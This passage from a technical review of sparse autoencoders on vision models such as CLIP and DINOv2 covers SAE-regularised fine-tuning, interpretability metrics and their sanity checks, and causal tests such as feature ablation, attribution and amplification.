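$$L = L_{\mathrm{class}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{res}} \lVert (r - r_0) - W_d (s - s_0) \rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda_{\mathrm{add}}}{p} \sum_{k:\, s_{0,k} = 0} |s_k| .$$

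The first penalty discourages changes to the embedding that the dictionary can't express. The second discourages features that were inactive before fine-tuning. Since TopK requires 16 active features, the second penalty strongly favors keeping the original ones and changing only their strengths. In one example, CLIP misclassified a pirate ship as a schooner, and both features were active. SAE-FT made the "pirate ship" feature stronger than the "schooner" feature, which corrected the prediction.

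To measure this shift, Morelli and colleagues averaged the cosine between each feature's decoder direction and the embedding of the correct class, weighted by the feature's strength. The average was 0.058 in the original model, 0.071 with the L2 penalty and 0.086 with SAE-FT. The stronger features therefore point more towards the correct class than in the original model, which may narrow the reconstruction-task gap. However, this measure does not include the rival class, so a feature that supports both classes equally would raise the average without increasing the margin.

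SAE-FT is only slightly more accurate than the L2 penalty. It scored 0.1 points higher on both ImageNet and the altered test sets, and the two had the same average, 87.8%, on four other image datasets. The largest difference was on photographs from wildlife cameras in new locations, where SAE-FT had an F1 score of 38.1 and the L2 penalty 34.7, although SAE-FT's score varied by 1.6 between runs. Most of the benefit thus comes from keeping the embeddings near their original positions, which doesn't require SAE features. The choice of SAE also matters, since raising $k$ from 16 to 32 without adjusting the penalties lowered accuracy on one altered test set from 78.5% to 72.0%.

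### Can an old SAE describe an adapted model?

The results for MaPLe and ordinary fine-tuning are compatible because the two methods change CLIP to different degrees. MaPLe keeps all of CLIP's weights fixed and learns a few tokens from a few examples. Ordinary fine-tuning updates the whole image encoder over ten passes through ImageNet, and its loss doesn't penalise moving the embeddings as long as the new head can classify them. The studies also measured different things. Lim and colleagues compared features aggregated over each class at layer 11, while Morelli and colleagues compared the 16 active features of each image at the output, where small changes in ranking affect the result.

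With the L2 penalty, CLIP gained 14.5 points on ImageNet even though the geometry of its embeddings stayed almost the same, so learning the task doesn't require large changes in the embeddings. This supports Lim and colleagues' view that much of the improvement can come from using existing features differently, even when all the weights can change.

After prompt-based adaptation, reusing an old SAE is reasonable if its FVU on the adapted activations is close to its original FVU and splicing it into the adapted model reduces accuracy only slightly. Neither check guarantees that the dictionary covers everything new, particularly in an unusual domain such as satellite images. After ordinary fine-tuning, an FVU above one means the old features no longer describe the activations, so researchers need a new SAE.

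Järve and colleagues' method can match the old features to the new ones. They apply the old SAE to the new activations and check whether each feature still ranks the images in the same order. They also train a new SAE independently and look for its feature with the most similar ranking. Taking the higher of the two correlations allows for features that have changed direction and features that the new SAE did not learn.

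Comparing SAE features before and after fine-tuning requires a baseline, because SAEs differ even when they are trained on the same backbone. When Delisle and Tan compared their DINOv2-base SAEs across training runs, the median cosine similarity between a decoder direction and its closest match was only 0.40. A researcher who finds few matches after fine-tuning should first check how well two SAEs trained on the original model match each other.

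## Does an interpretable or class-specific feature show what the model uses?

Researchers usually judge SAE features by how similar their top-activating images are, how well a description or annotation fits them, or how well they predict the label. These scores concern what activates a feature and leave out its decoder direction and the classification head, so they can't show whether the model uses the feature.

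### A watermark that gives away the class

Suppose a dataset contains photographs of horses, cows and sheep, and all the horse photographs come from an agency that watermarks its pictures. An SAE trained on the CLS token just before the head has learned features for manes, wool and the watermark, and their decoder directions are perpendicular. The table gives the dot product of each decoder direction with the head's weights for each class, with the scale of the layer normalisation held fixed.

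| Class | Mane | Wool | Watermark | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Cow | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Sheep | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |

If a horse photograph has a mane strength of 2 and a watermark strength of 3, the logits are 3.2 for horse, 1.7 for cow and 1.2 for sheep. Without the watermark feature, they are 2, 0.5 and 0. The watermark raises all three logits by 1.2, so the margin between horse and cow stays at 1.5. The increase is equal because the watermark's decoder direction has a dot product of zero with every class-difference vector.

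*Sparse probing* trains a small classifier, or probe, to predict a label from one or a few features. A probe that uses the watermark feature identifies every horse. If the mane is hidden in 10% of the horse photographs, a probe that uses the mane feature misses that 10%. Probing therefore ranks the watermark feature first, and label entropy gives it a perfect score of zero. But the model classifies every horse with a hidden mane as a cow, even though its activations contain the watermark feature, which would have given the right answer.

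Zero-shot CLIP could have a head like this if the text embeddings of the three class names are equally similar to the watermark direction. A linear head trained on these photographs would probably learn to use the watermark, since that lowers the classification loss. The probing score would be the same for both heads, even though only the trained head's predictions would depend on the watermark.

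### Whales, warships and new classifiers

Two papers by one group make the best case that SAE features contain class information. In *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on the CLS token at each of the 40 layers of a large DINOv2 model. They compared the features with WordNet, a database that arranges ImageNet's classes in a hierarchy. For each feature, they found the smallest WordNet group containing all the classes that activate the feature. The feature's *ontological coverage* is the share of classes in that group that activate the feature.

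A feature that is active on ImageNet's grey whales and killer whales, and on nothing else, has a coverage of 1. If it is also active on sports cars, the smallest WordNet group that contains all three classes includes most of ImageNet, and the coverage falls almost to zero. At layer 24, most features were active either on a single class or on many unrelated ones. Ninety features at layer 36 exactly matched a WordNet group of more than one class, such as whales, woodwind instruments or warships. DINOv2 learned without labels, so it wasn't taught these categories.

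In the first layers, SAEs reconstructed the CLS token very well with few active features, but linear classifiers couldn't predict the class from that token. The CLS token starts out the same for every image, so in these layers it is easy to reconstruct because it contains almost no information about the image.

The second paper, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025), includes random vectors as a control. Over all 40 layers, 479 of 491,520 SAE features had a coverage above 0.99, compared with 6 of the same number of random vectors and none of the model's 61,440 original coordinates. The SAE count is about 80 times the random one, but only 0.1% of all SAE features. Some of the 479 may be features for a single class, which have a coverage of 1 by definition.

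Olson and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on ImageNet, using either the original CLS activations or all the SAE features. They then tested these classifiers on other collections of images from ImageNet's classes:

| Accuracy | DINOv2 | DINOv2 with SAE | CLIP | CLIP with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation images | 83.23% | 83.84% | 79.67% | 81.85% |
| ImageNet-V2 (new photographs) | 75.00% | 75.46% | 70.16% | 72.54% |
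| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 62.18% | 63.38% | 53.50% | 53.83% |
| ImageNet-A (difficult photographs) | 58.19% | 61.83% | 42.07% | 39.56% |
| ImageNet-R (art and cartoons) | 75.15% | 66.31% | 57.54% | 55.77% |

The SAE features retain most of the class information and sometimes make it easier to use. On ordinary ImageNet images, they raised accuracy for both models. SAEs trained without a sparsity penalty gave results similar to the original activations, so a longer code alone doesn't explain the gain. Results on unfamiliar images are mixed, although Olson and colleagues conclude that SAE features generalise better to them. Accuracy rose in five of the eight comparisons on the four altered test sets and fell in three. Averaged over those test sets, it fell by 0.9 points for DINOv2 and 0.4 for CLIP, mainly because of a large loss on art and cartoons. Olson and colleagues also note that more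 tuning might have improved the classifiers that used the original activations.

Like the newly trained classifiers on outlier tokens, these don't show how much of the information another classifier uses. The first paper suggests causal interventions as future work.

### Do the top images resemble one another?

Pach and colleagues defined the *monosemanticity score* in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. Let $a_n$ be the feature's activation on image $n$, rescaled to lie between zero and one, and let $s_{nm}$ be the cosine similarity of images $n$ and $m$ according to a separate image encoder, usually DINOv2. The score is the average similarity of all pairs of images, weighted by how strongly both activate the feature:

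$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m}.$$

The paper describes the score this way in words, but its printed formula divides by the number of image pairs instead of the total weight, which gives much lower scores for rare features. If a feature is fully active on 1% of the images and these are nearly identical, the weighted average is about 1, while the printed formula gives about 0.0001. The paper reports scores of up to 1.00, which fit the weighted average.

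People mostly agree with the score. Pach and colleagues showed 71 participants the top 16 images for each of two features side by side and asked which set's images looked more alike and focused on the same thing. Across 1,000 questions, the majority answer matched the score 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement rose from 55.7% when the two features' scores differed by less than 0.1 to 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9.

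The best feature's score can make an SAE look better than it is. The best feature scored higher in wider SAEs, but scores across all features improved only until the SAE was four times as wide as the activation, and then declined. Stricter sparsity raised the scores but worsened reconstruction. The fraction of variance unexplained was 0.69 with one active feature per image and 0.25 with 50.

The images that activate a feature most strongly can look alike even if the feature doesn't affect the predicted class. Horse photographs with the same watermark would also resemble one another. In ViSAEBench, monosemanticity didn't predict fine-grained classification performance.

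Pach and colleagues also intervened on features in LLaVA, a language model that reads images through CLIP. They gave it a blank white picture and asked for a short love poem. As they increased the value of a "pencil" feature, the poem turned to the attributes of pencils and finally to pencils alone. They then tested 1,000 features by asking for a one-word description of the white picture. The similarity between the answer and the feature's top images rose from 0.212 to 0.259. For comparison, random pairs of images and class names scored 0.185 and correct pairs 0.283. LLaVA can therefore respond to these decoder directions. But they set the feature to 100 on every token, so the experiment doesn't show how much LLaVA's answers depend on the feature at its ordinary strength.

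### Can a description predict the activations?

An *automated interpretability score* measures how well a written description of a feature predicts when it is active. Chiaburu and colleagues adapted this method from language models to images. They divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid, and LLaVA writes a caption for each square. For each feature, they select the ten images with the highest average activation. A second language model, Gemma, receives the captions and activations for five of these images and describes what the feature stands for. Gemma then receives only the captions for the other five and for five random images, and uses its description to predict the activation in each square. Shuffling the captions as a control reduced the correlation between predicted and true activations from 0.35 to −0.01, so Gemma's predictions do depend on what the captions describe.

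Chiaburu and colleagues checked the score against human judgement by asking 16 people to do Gemma's task for two features, "branches" and "water". Across 14 images, Gemma's scores correlated with the participants' scores at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). Most participants identified both features correctly, so the study doesn't show whether people and Gemma also agree about features that are hard to name, the ones a low score should identify.

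The main experiment compared 27 SAEs, each with 12,288 features. They cover every combination of three SAE types, three backbones (DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard ViT) and three datasets (CUB-200, Caltech101 and 100 classes of ImageNet). One of the types, matching pursuit, selects features one at a time, always taking the one that best fits what is still missing from the reconstruction. These are the averages for each type:

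| SAE type | Active features per patch | FVU | Monosemanticity | Automated interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | about 6,100 | 0.04 | 0.040 | 0.26 |
| TopK | about 2,400 | 0.06 | 0.022 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 100 | 0.05 | 0.006 | 0.35 |

The three types reconstruct about equally well, but the two interpretability scores rank them differently. Matching pursuit has the best automated score and the worst monosemanticity. Across the 27 SAEs, neither score correlated strongly with the other or with any standard measure, and Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single metric is enough to verify interpretability. They also write in the abstract that the standard measures don't correlate with one another. That is slightly too strong, because three pairs, all among sparsity and two measures of the dictionary's geometry, exceeded their correlation threshold of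 0.6.

The disagreement over matching pursuit may come from the formula for the monosemanticity score. Chiaburu and colleagues used the version that divides by the number of image pairs, which penalises rare features. In all nine combinations of backbone and dataset, the score falls from ReLU to TopK to matching pursuit, as does the number of active features. The experiment also compares averages over whole SAEs, so the two scores could still identify the same features as interpretable within a single SAE.

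The ReLU and TopK SAEs are also unusually dense. They use several times as many active features as the activations have dimensions (384 or 768). Their low scores are weak evidence about SAEs with 32 active features, a common choice in work on vision transformers.

A low automated score can also result from the captions. If LLaVA's caption omits a subtle texture, Gemma can't predict a feature that responds to it. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that errors can build up along this chain, and many of Gemma's proposals used rather generic terms.

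### Annotated attributes and edited photographs

Human annotations make it possible to evaluate features without captions. The bird photographs in CUB-200 are labelled for 312 attributes, such as bill shape and breast pattern, and the photographs of everyday scenes in COCO for 80 kinds of object. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used these labels to evaluate SAEs with 128 to 4,096 features on the final CLS tokens of CLIP ViT-L/14 and DINOv2 ViT-S/14.

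For each attribute, a search procedure selects up to three features and predicts that the attribute is present whenever any of them is active. The search allows several features because an SAE may split "striped belly" into one feature for stripes and another for bellies. The matching score is the F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of images with the attribute that are found. If 100 images have the attribute and the features are active on 80 of these and on 40 others, the shares are 67% and 80%, and the F1 score is 0.73.

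A feature can match an attribute only because the attribute often appears alongside what the feature detects. The four top images for one feature that matched "sports ball" all related to tennis, but one showed no ball. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to change one attribute of a bird, or remove one kind of object from a scene, without changing the rest of the picture. After automatic and manual checks, they kept 2,933 pairs of bird photographs and 2,534 pairs of scenes.

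The edit score adds up how often the matched features respond in the right direction. Suppose adding spots to birds raises the share of images with an active "spotted" feature from 20% to 70% and lowers the share with an active "solid colour" feature from 80% to 40%. The score is then 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. The maximum is 2, or 1 for the scenes, where the edits only remove objects.

The matching score fell clearly for an untrained SAE and for random activations, and the edit score fell almost to zero, but the average monosemanticity score hardly changed on either dataset. Pach and colleagues designed the monosemanticity score for single features, so this result doesn't invalidate it for comparing two features, but it does make a high average poor evidence that an SAE has learned anything.

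Features matched to other attributes should not change after an edit. They switched on or off in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes, so the responses were fairly specific. Some of these changes may come from faulty edits, since a blind check rejected about 11% of the bird pairs that had passed the automatic filter.

Features that matched an attribute well didn't always respond well to edits. With TopK SAEs on CLIP's activations of birds, the matching score rose with dictionary size up to 2,048 features, while the edit score peaked at a smaller size and then dropped sharply. With more features to choose from, the search can more easily find some that match an attribute by chance. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderately sized dictionaries. At every size, the SAE features matched the attributes less well than linear classifiers trained on the original activations, so the activations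 contain attribute information that no small set of features captures.

The edits provide causal evidence of what activates a feature, but not of how the feature affects the prediction. The watermark feature would pass this test too, because erasing the watermark from the photograph would switch the feature off, but the model would still predict "horse". Even if an edit did change the predicted class, it would alter many features at once, so one couldn't tell which was responsible.

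### Random features can score well

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how well an SAE can score when much of it is random. They worked mainly with language models, but an appendix covers CLIP ViT-B/32. There, they compared published SAEs from layers 3, 5, 7 and 9 with copies whose weights were entirely random. From each SAE, they chose features active less than 0.1% of the time and showed ImageNet images from several activation levels, not only the strongest. Some trained features at layers 3 and 9 had a clearer common theme than the random ones. At layers 5 and 7, many trained features were ambiguous, and the difference from random features wasn't always clear.

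This comparison is purely visual, so it doesn't measure how large the difference is. It makes sense that random features sometimes look meaningful, because a random encoder still takes CLIP's real activations as input, and similar pictures lie close together in those activations. Pictures that score highly along any one direction therefore tend to have something in common, and among thousands of random directions a few will point towards a recognisable group.

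The measurements come from language models. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 features on Gemma-2-2B while keeping some of the weights at or near their random starting values. One version fixes the decoder directions and trains only the encoder, and another fixes the encoder directions. In a "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction can move as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stays at least 0.8. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with an average of 160 active features.

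| SAE | FVU | Probing with one feature | Probing with five features | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Chance accuracy for probing is 0.5. The last column measures whether transferring feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris", for example, changes the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan without changing its answer for the language spoken there. On automated interpretability, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one scored 0.90.

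Korznikov and colleagues say that the baselines match trained SAEs, but no single baseline does so on every measure. Among the baselines, the frozen decoder comes closest in single-feature probing, and the soft-frozen decoder does best in editing. Across several models and layers, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons for reconstruction, 21 of 30 for single-feature probing and 20 of 30 for editing. But the gaps are often small, and a researcher who saw only a baseline's scores might well consider that baseline a success.

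The soft-frozen SAE is also less random than its name suggests. Each decoder direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point, but it can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a useful direction that was perpendicular to that starting point. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction would typically reach 0.02. But this freedom doesn't explain most of the result. With a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a cosine of only 0.31, probing accuracy was still 0.64 and the editing score 0.68.

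These results show that good scores are not enough to conclude that an SAE has found the features the model uses. The trained features may still be meaningful, since a trained SAE and a partly random one may both score well on activations that are already well organised. Some tests may also still be useful. Klotz and colleagues' matching and edit scores did separate trained SAEs from random ones, although their untrained SAE was an easier baseline to beat than one with half of its weights trained. A useful next step for vision transformers would be to run the matching and edit tests on the partly frozen baselines.

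Artificial data allow a more direct check, because the true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features, with an average of 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four types of SAE all reached an FVU of about 0.29. TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the other three only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. If the same happens in vision transformers, a feature that matters only for a rare class could easily be missing from the dictionary, regardless of how the dictionary's other features score.

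### Features that these scores would miss

A model can also rely on features that do badly on all of these scores. For example, removing massive activations can sharply reduce CLIP's accuracy, even though they hardly vary from image to image. Klotz and colleagues suspect that some of the features they couldn't match to any attribute represent backgrounds or low-level properties that are still important to the model.

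In principle, a classifier could rely entirely on features that are neither interpretable nor class-specific. Ten on-or-off features have 1,024 possible patterns, enough to give each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes its own. If we assign the patterns at random, each feature is active on about 500 unrelated classes. Its top images would show no common theme, and its label entropy would be about 9 bits, close to the maximum of 10. A probe that reads only one of these features could rule out only about half the classes.

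Yet a linear head can classify perfectly from all ten features. For each class, it adds one point for every active feature in the class's pattern, subtracts one for every active feature outside it, and then subtracts the number of features in the pattern. The correct class scores zero and every other class scores −1 or less. Ablating a single active feature almost always produces the pattern of a different class, so the prediction changes and reveals the head's dependence on that feature.

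## How can one test whether a decision depends on a feature?

The direct test is to change the feature inside the model and see whether the prediction changes. Removing a feature that is active at its ordinary strength shows whether the model relies on it for the tested images. Turning a feature far up shows only that it can change the output, which may be true even if the model never relies on it. In experiments on frozen vision models, the best evidence of reliance is for groups of features. Single features have changed predictions in selected images, but their effects were tiny in the one study that measured several of them systematically.

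### Removing one feature

Suppose feature $j$ is active with strength $z_j$ on the activation $x$. *Feature ablation* subtracts the feature's contribution, runs the rest of the model, and records the change in the margin:

$$x' = x - z_j d_j = (\hat{x} - z_j d_j) + (x - \hat{x}), \qquad \Delta_j = M(x') - M(x).$$

The second form of $x'$ shows that the SAE's error, $x - \hat{x}$, stays in the activation. Feeding the model only $\hat{x} - z_j d_j$ would mix the effect of removing the feature with the effect of replacing $x$ with its reconstruction. With an SAE on patch tokens, the researcher subtracts the feature from every patch where it is active, using each patch's own $z_j$.

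A negative $\Delta_j$ means that the feature supported the predicted class. After the edit, the strongest rival may be a different class. Keeping the original rival measures the evidence between two fixed classes, and choosing the rival again shows whether the prediction has changed, so both results are worth recording.

Stevens and colleagues tried such edits on CLIP ViT-B/16. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on patch activations from layer 11. They also trained a linear head on the final CLS token, which classified the birds of CUB-200 with 79.9% accuracy. When they suppressed a "blue feathers" feature in a photograph of a blue jay, the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. Suppressing "yellow feathers" changed the prediction from tropical kingbird to gray kingbird, and suppressing a feature for black necklace markings changed it from Canada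 warbler to Wilson's warbler.

They also edited DINOv2 activations in a model that labels every patch of a scene. Suppressing a "sand" feature in all patches changed the labels of sandy patches to "earth, ground" or "water" and left the other labels nearly unchanged. Suppressing a "car" feature removed the cars, and also a van, from the labels of a street scene.

These cases suggest that the model relied on the features in these pictures, because each change was the one you would expect from the feature's top images. But Stevens and colleagues found the features by manual exploration and present the edits as qualitative demonstrations, so we can't tell how often a similar edit would fail. Their interface also lets users set a feature below zero, which does more than remove it. If the prediction changes only below zero, that shows the feature's direction can affect the output, but not that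 the model was relying on the feature.

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* compares the average effect of suppressing a feature with that of blurring the corresponding part of the photograph. Its classifier is ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network and not a ViT, which distinguishes 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. The SAE has 8,192 features and represents the final 7 × 7 grid of activations. The study examined eight features with recognisable themes, such as landing gear and cabin windows, each on the 50 test patches that activated it most. The margin here is the logit of the true class minus the highest logit among the other classes.

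| Intervention | Average drop in margin | Predictions changed | Drop in margin for random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur the patch | 0.623 | 1.5% | 0.110 |
| Blur the patch and its neighbours | 4.909 | 22.0% | 1.106 |
| Suppress the feature at one position | 0.007 | 0% | 0.000 |
| Suppress the feature everywhere | 0.113 | 0% | 0.001 |

The features are active in regions that matter to the decision, but no single feature provides much of the evidence. The largest drop in the margin from suppressing one feature everywhere was 0.352, for a feature whose top 50 patches all showed Boeing 747s. Suppressing the most strongly active of the eight features, a cabin-window feature, lowered the margin by only 0.016.

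The random control for suppression is weak, as in the PatchSAE experiment, because most random features are inactive. The study also tested the features on the same patches it had used to choose them. This tends to exaggerate effects, so finding only tiny ones makes the negative result more convincing. The classifier does seem to rely on these features normally, but only slightly.

### Estimating the effect from the gradient

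Ablation needs a separate run of the later layers for every feature and image, which is slow for a dictionary with tens of thousands of features. *Attribution* estimates all the effects from one backward pass:

$$\Delta_j \approx -z_j\, d_j \cdot \nabla M(x).$$

The estimate is exact if the slope of the margin along $d_j$ is constant between $x$ and $x'$. This is the case just before a linear head when the layer normalisation's scale and the rival class are fixed. The gradient is then the class-difference vector, and the estimate equals the feature's contribution to the margin with a minus sign. Otherwise the true change depends on the average slope along the path:

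$$\Delta_j = -z_j \int_0^1 d_j \cdot \nabla M(x - t z_j d_j)\, dt .$$

A single gradient can be far from that average. Suppose the margin depends on a later neuron that computes $\max(0, a - 1)$, where $a = 1.1$ is the feature's strength. Removing the feature lowers the neuron's value from 0.1 to 0. But the neuron's slope at $a = 1.1$ is 1, so attribution predicts a drop of 1.1, eleven times the actual drop. Averaging the gradient over several points on the path reduces this error but requires more passes through the model.

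Attribution is therefore useful for shortlisting features to test by ablation, but it may miss important features whose gradient is zero.

### When two features hide each other

Suppose a later layer contains a unit that computes $\min(1, a + b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of a "comb" feature and a "feathers" feature, and the logit for "hen" rises with this unit. An MLP can build such a unit from two neurons, as $\max(0, a+b) - \max(0, a+b-1)$. In a photograph with $a = b = 1$, ablation gives these results:

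| Features removed | Value of the unit |
|---|---|
| None | min(1, 2) = 1 |
| Comb | min(1, 1) = 1 |
| Feathers | min(1, 1) = 1 |
| Both | min(1, 0) = 0 |

Removing either feature alone doesn't change the unit's output, but removing both reduces it to zero. Attribution also gives zero for each feature, because the output is constant around $a + b = 2$. A researcher who tests features one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

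Ablating features one at a time can also exaggerate their combined effect. If a unit computes $\max(0, a + b - 1)$ and $a = b = 1$, removing either feature lowers the unit from 1 to 0. The two effects therefore add up to 2, twice the unit's original value.

Neither problem can occur between features just before a linear head with a fixed normalisation scale. For a fixed rival $r$, removing a group $G$ of features changes the margin by

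$$M(x') - M(x) = -\sum_{j \in G} z_j\,(w_c - w_r)\cdot d_j ,$$

which is exactly the sum of the single effects. If removing the comb feature changes nothing and removing the feathers feature changes nothing, removing both changes nothing. The predicted class can still make the features look redundant. If the margin is 3 and each feature contributes 2, removing one leaves a margin of 1 and the same prediction, while removing both gives −1 and a different one. The margin reveals each feature's contribution, whereas a count of changed predictions misses it.

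After the edit, ConvNeXt only averages the 49 positions, normalises the result and applies a linear head, so features have little opportunity to mask each other's effects. The small effects in the aircraft results more likely mean that the evidence is spread over many features, as the study suggests. If the effects add, it would take about 43 features of average effect to match the drop of 4.9 caused by blurring the larger region.

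### Removing groups: blond hair and written labels

Ablating related features together accounts for both hidden redundancy and evidence spread across features. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, did this with CLIP ViT-B/32 and SAEs of 49,152 features. One task was to classify the celebrity portraits of CelebA as male or female, where blond hair can mislead the model. For each layer, they selected the features whose average activation was higher on blond people than on others by a margin chosen on validation images. They then set these features to zero and measured accuracy on separate test images.

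Across 58 combinations of layer and SAE, the best result in the group with the lowest accuracy was a rise from 77.78% to 81.11%. These percentages fit a group of 180 images, which would make the gain six images. The consistency of the results is more convincing than the size of this gain, because accuracy in this group didn't fall in any combination and removing random features never changed it. Under a looser rule, which let accuracy in the other groups fall by up to 4%, this group's accuracy reached 86.67%.

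The test removes features at their ordinary strength and uses new images, so it is evidence that CLIP normally relies on something these features represent. Removing the features improved the predictions, so the reliance was harmful here. The random features are again a weak comparison, because Joseph and colleagues don't describe matching them for how often or how strongly they are active.

The effect was larger for *typographic attacks*, in which someone writes the name of a wrong class, such as "tiger", on a picture. Joseph and colleagues added text to ImageNet photographs and selected the features that responded to it. They also included features with similar decoder directions, for a total of 495, or 1% of the dictionary. Removing these features at the last layer raised accuracy on three separate sets of attacked pictures from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67%, and from 54% to 79%. Accuracy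 on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by 0.7 points.

The attack makes CLIP misclassify pictures, and removing 495 features that respond to writing undoes part of the damage on pictures that weren't used to choose the features. Among these experiments, this is the strongest evidence that CLIP normally relies on such features. The evidence applies to the 495 features as a group, and many of them may contribute nothing. A stricter control would remove 495 other features that are equally active on the same pictures.

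### Keeping only some of the features

Instead of removing a set of features $S$, a researcher can keep only that set:

$$x_{\mathrm{keep}} = b_{\mathrm{pre}} + \sum_{j \in S} z_j d_j .$$

Keeping only the chosen features tests whether they are sufficient for the decision, while ablation tests whether they are necessary. In the hen example, keeping only the comb feature gives $\min(1, 1) = 1$, so it is sufficient even though it isn't necessary. A feature that is sufficient but has no effect when removed is probably redundant.

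Leaving out the SAE's error, as in the formula, means that even the full set of features can't do better than the ordinary splice. Adding the error back avoids that loss, but the error may contain class information, which is then credited to the chosen features. The remedy is to run both versions and compare each with a run in which $S$ is empty. The choice of $S$ can also give away part of the answer, as it did in Lim and colleagues' masking experiment with PatchSAE, which chose the features to keep by each image's true class.

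Kim, Kim and colleagues apply the idea to a whole network in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*. They analysed 6,600 SAE features across all layers and replaced the ViT's computations with interpretable features in the residual stream. If a replacement gives the right class, its features are enough for the task. Testing whether the original model reaches its answer in the same way requires interventions on that model.

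### Turning a feature up

*Amplification* replaces the strength $z_j$ with a larger value $s$, so the edited activation is $x + (s - z_j)\,d_j$. At a linear head with a fixed scale and rival, this gives no more information than ablation, because doubling a feature raises the margin by as much as removing it lowers it. The two tests differ most when the feature is inactive. If a "dragon" feature has a strength of zero on a picture of a teapot, ablating it changes nothing, but a high enough $s$ may make CLIP answer "dragon" even though the feature had no part in the original prediction.

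Joseph and colleagues measured how many features can steer CLIP in this way. They set one feature at a time to 150 on all patches and compared the image with the text embeddings of 5,000 concepts. Their steerability score, based on the squared changes in the concepts' probabilities, is near 1 if all the probability moves to one concept and near $1/n$ if it spreads evenly over $n$ concepts. Of 12,000 features from layer 11, 1,322 (11%) scored above 0.10, and about 100 moved nearly all the probability to a single concept.

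They chose 150 because higher values made no further difference. This limit exists because of layer normalisation. As $s$ grows, $s\,d_j$ outweighs the rest of the activation, and normalisation scales the sum back to a standard size, so the result comes to depend on $d_j$ and hardly at all on the picture. The score therefore describes which concepts a decoder direction resembles on its own. It doesn't measure how much CLIP relies on the feature in real photographs, and a feature with a low score may still matter in combination with others.

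Joseph and colleagues also report that SAE features gave access to about 550 of the 5,000 concepts, compared with about 50 for the model's original neurons. They sampled a quarter of each, about 12,000 features and 192 neurons. The SAE offers more concepts because it has 64 times as many units, but the neurons gave access to more concepts per unit.

Extreme values can also activate parts of the model that real images never activate. Suppose a later neuron computes $\max(0, a - 10)$, where $a$ is the feature's strength. If $a$ never exceeds 5 on real photographs, the neuron always outputs zero on them. At $a = 150$ it outputs 140, and its effect may dominate the model's output. Amplification is more informative when the feature is already active and its new strength stays within the range found on real images. Trying several values in that range shows whether the output changes gradually or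 only near the top of the range.

### Ablated activations can be unnatural too

Removing a feature changes the activation less than setting the feature to 150 does, but it can still produce an activation that no photograph would, such as one with every normal component of a bird except the beak. A drop in the margin may therefore be partly the model's response to an unfamiliar activation.

Replacing the feature's strength with its average $\bar{z}_j$, instead of zero, is often less disruptive:

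$$x' = x - (z_j - \bar{z}_j)\,d_j .$$

For most sparse features, it makes little difference whether one replaces the feature's strength with zero or with its average. If a feature is active on 1% of patches with a strength of 5, its average is 0.05, so replacing it with the average subtracts 4.95 instead of 5. But if a feature's strength averages 50 and stays between 49 and 51 on every image, replacing it with zero subtracts about 50, while replacing it with the average changes the activation by at most 1. Using zero tests whether the model depends on the feature at all, and using the average tests whether the model depends on the feature's variation between images. The average is usually the better choice for class decisions. CLIP, for example, depends on its massive activations but hardly uses their variation. Another option is to copy the strength from a real image of a different class.

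Removing a strong feature also changes the scale of the layer normalisation. Repeating the calculation with the scale fixed at its original value separates this effect from the feature's direct contribution.

### Editing the classifier's weights

Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, edits the weights of the classification head instead of the activations. He fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, and trained an autoencoder with an L1 penalty on the final CLS token. Its encoder has no ReLU, so features can have negative strengths. For each class, he found the feature with the largest average strength, positive or negative. With $d_{jk}$ for coordinate $k$ of that feature's decoder direction, the edit changes the head's weights for every class $i$ to

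$$w'_{ik} = w_{ik}\,\max(0,\, 1 - \alpha\,|d_{jk}|).$$

Raising $\alpha$ for the main "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to near zero and left the other classes largely unaffected. Raising it for the main features of the other classes gave similar results. Each edit mostly harmed one class, which is good evidence that the decoder directions are related to the classes.

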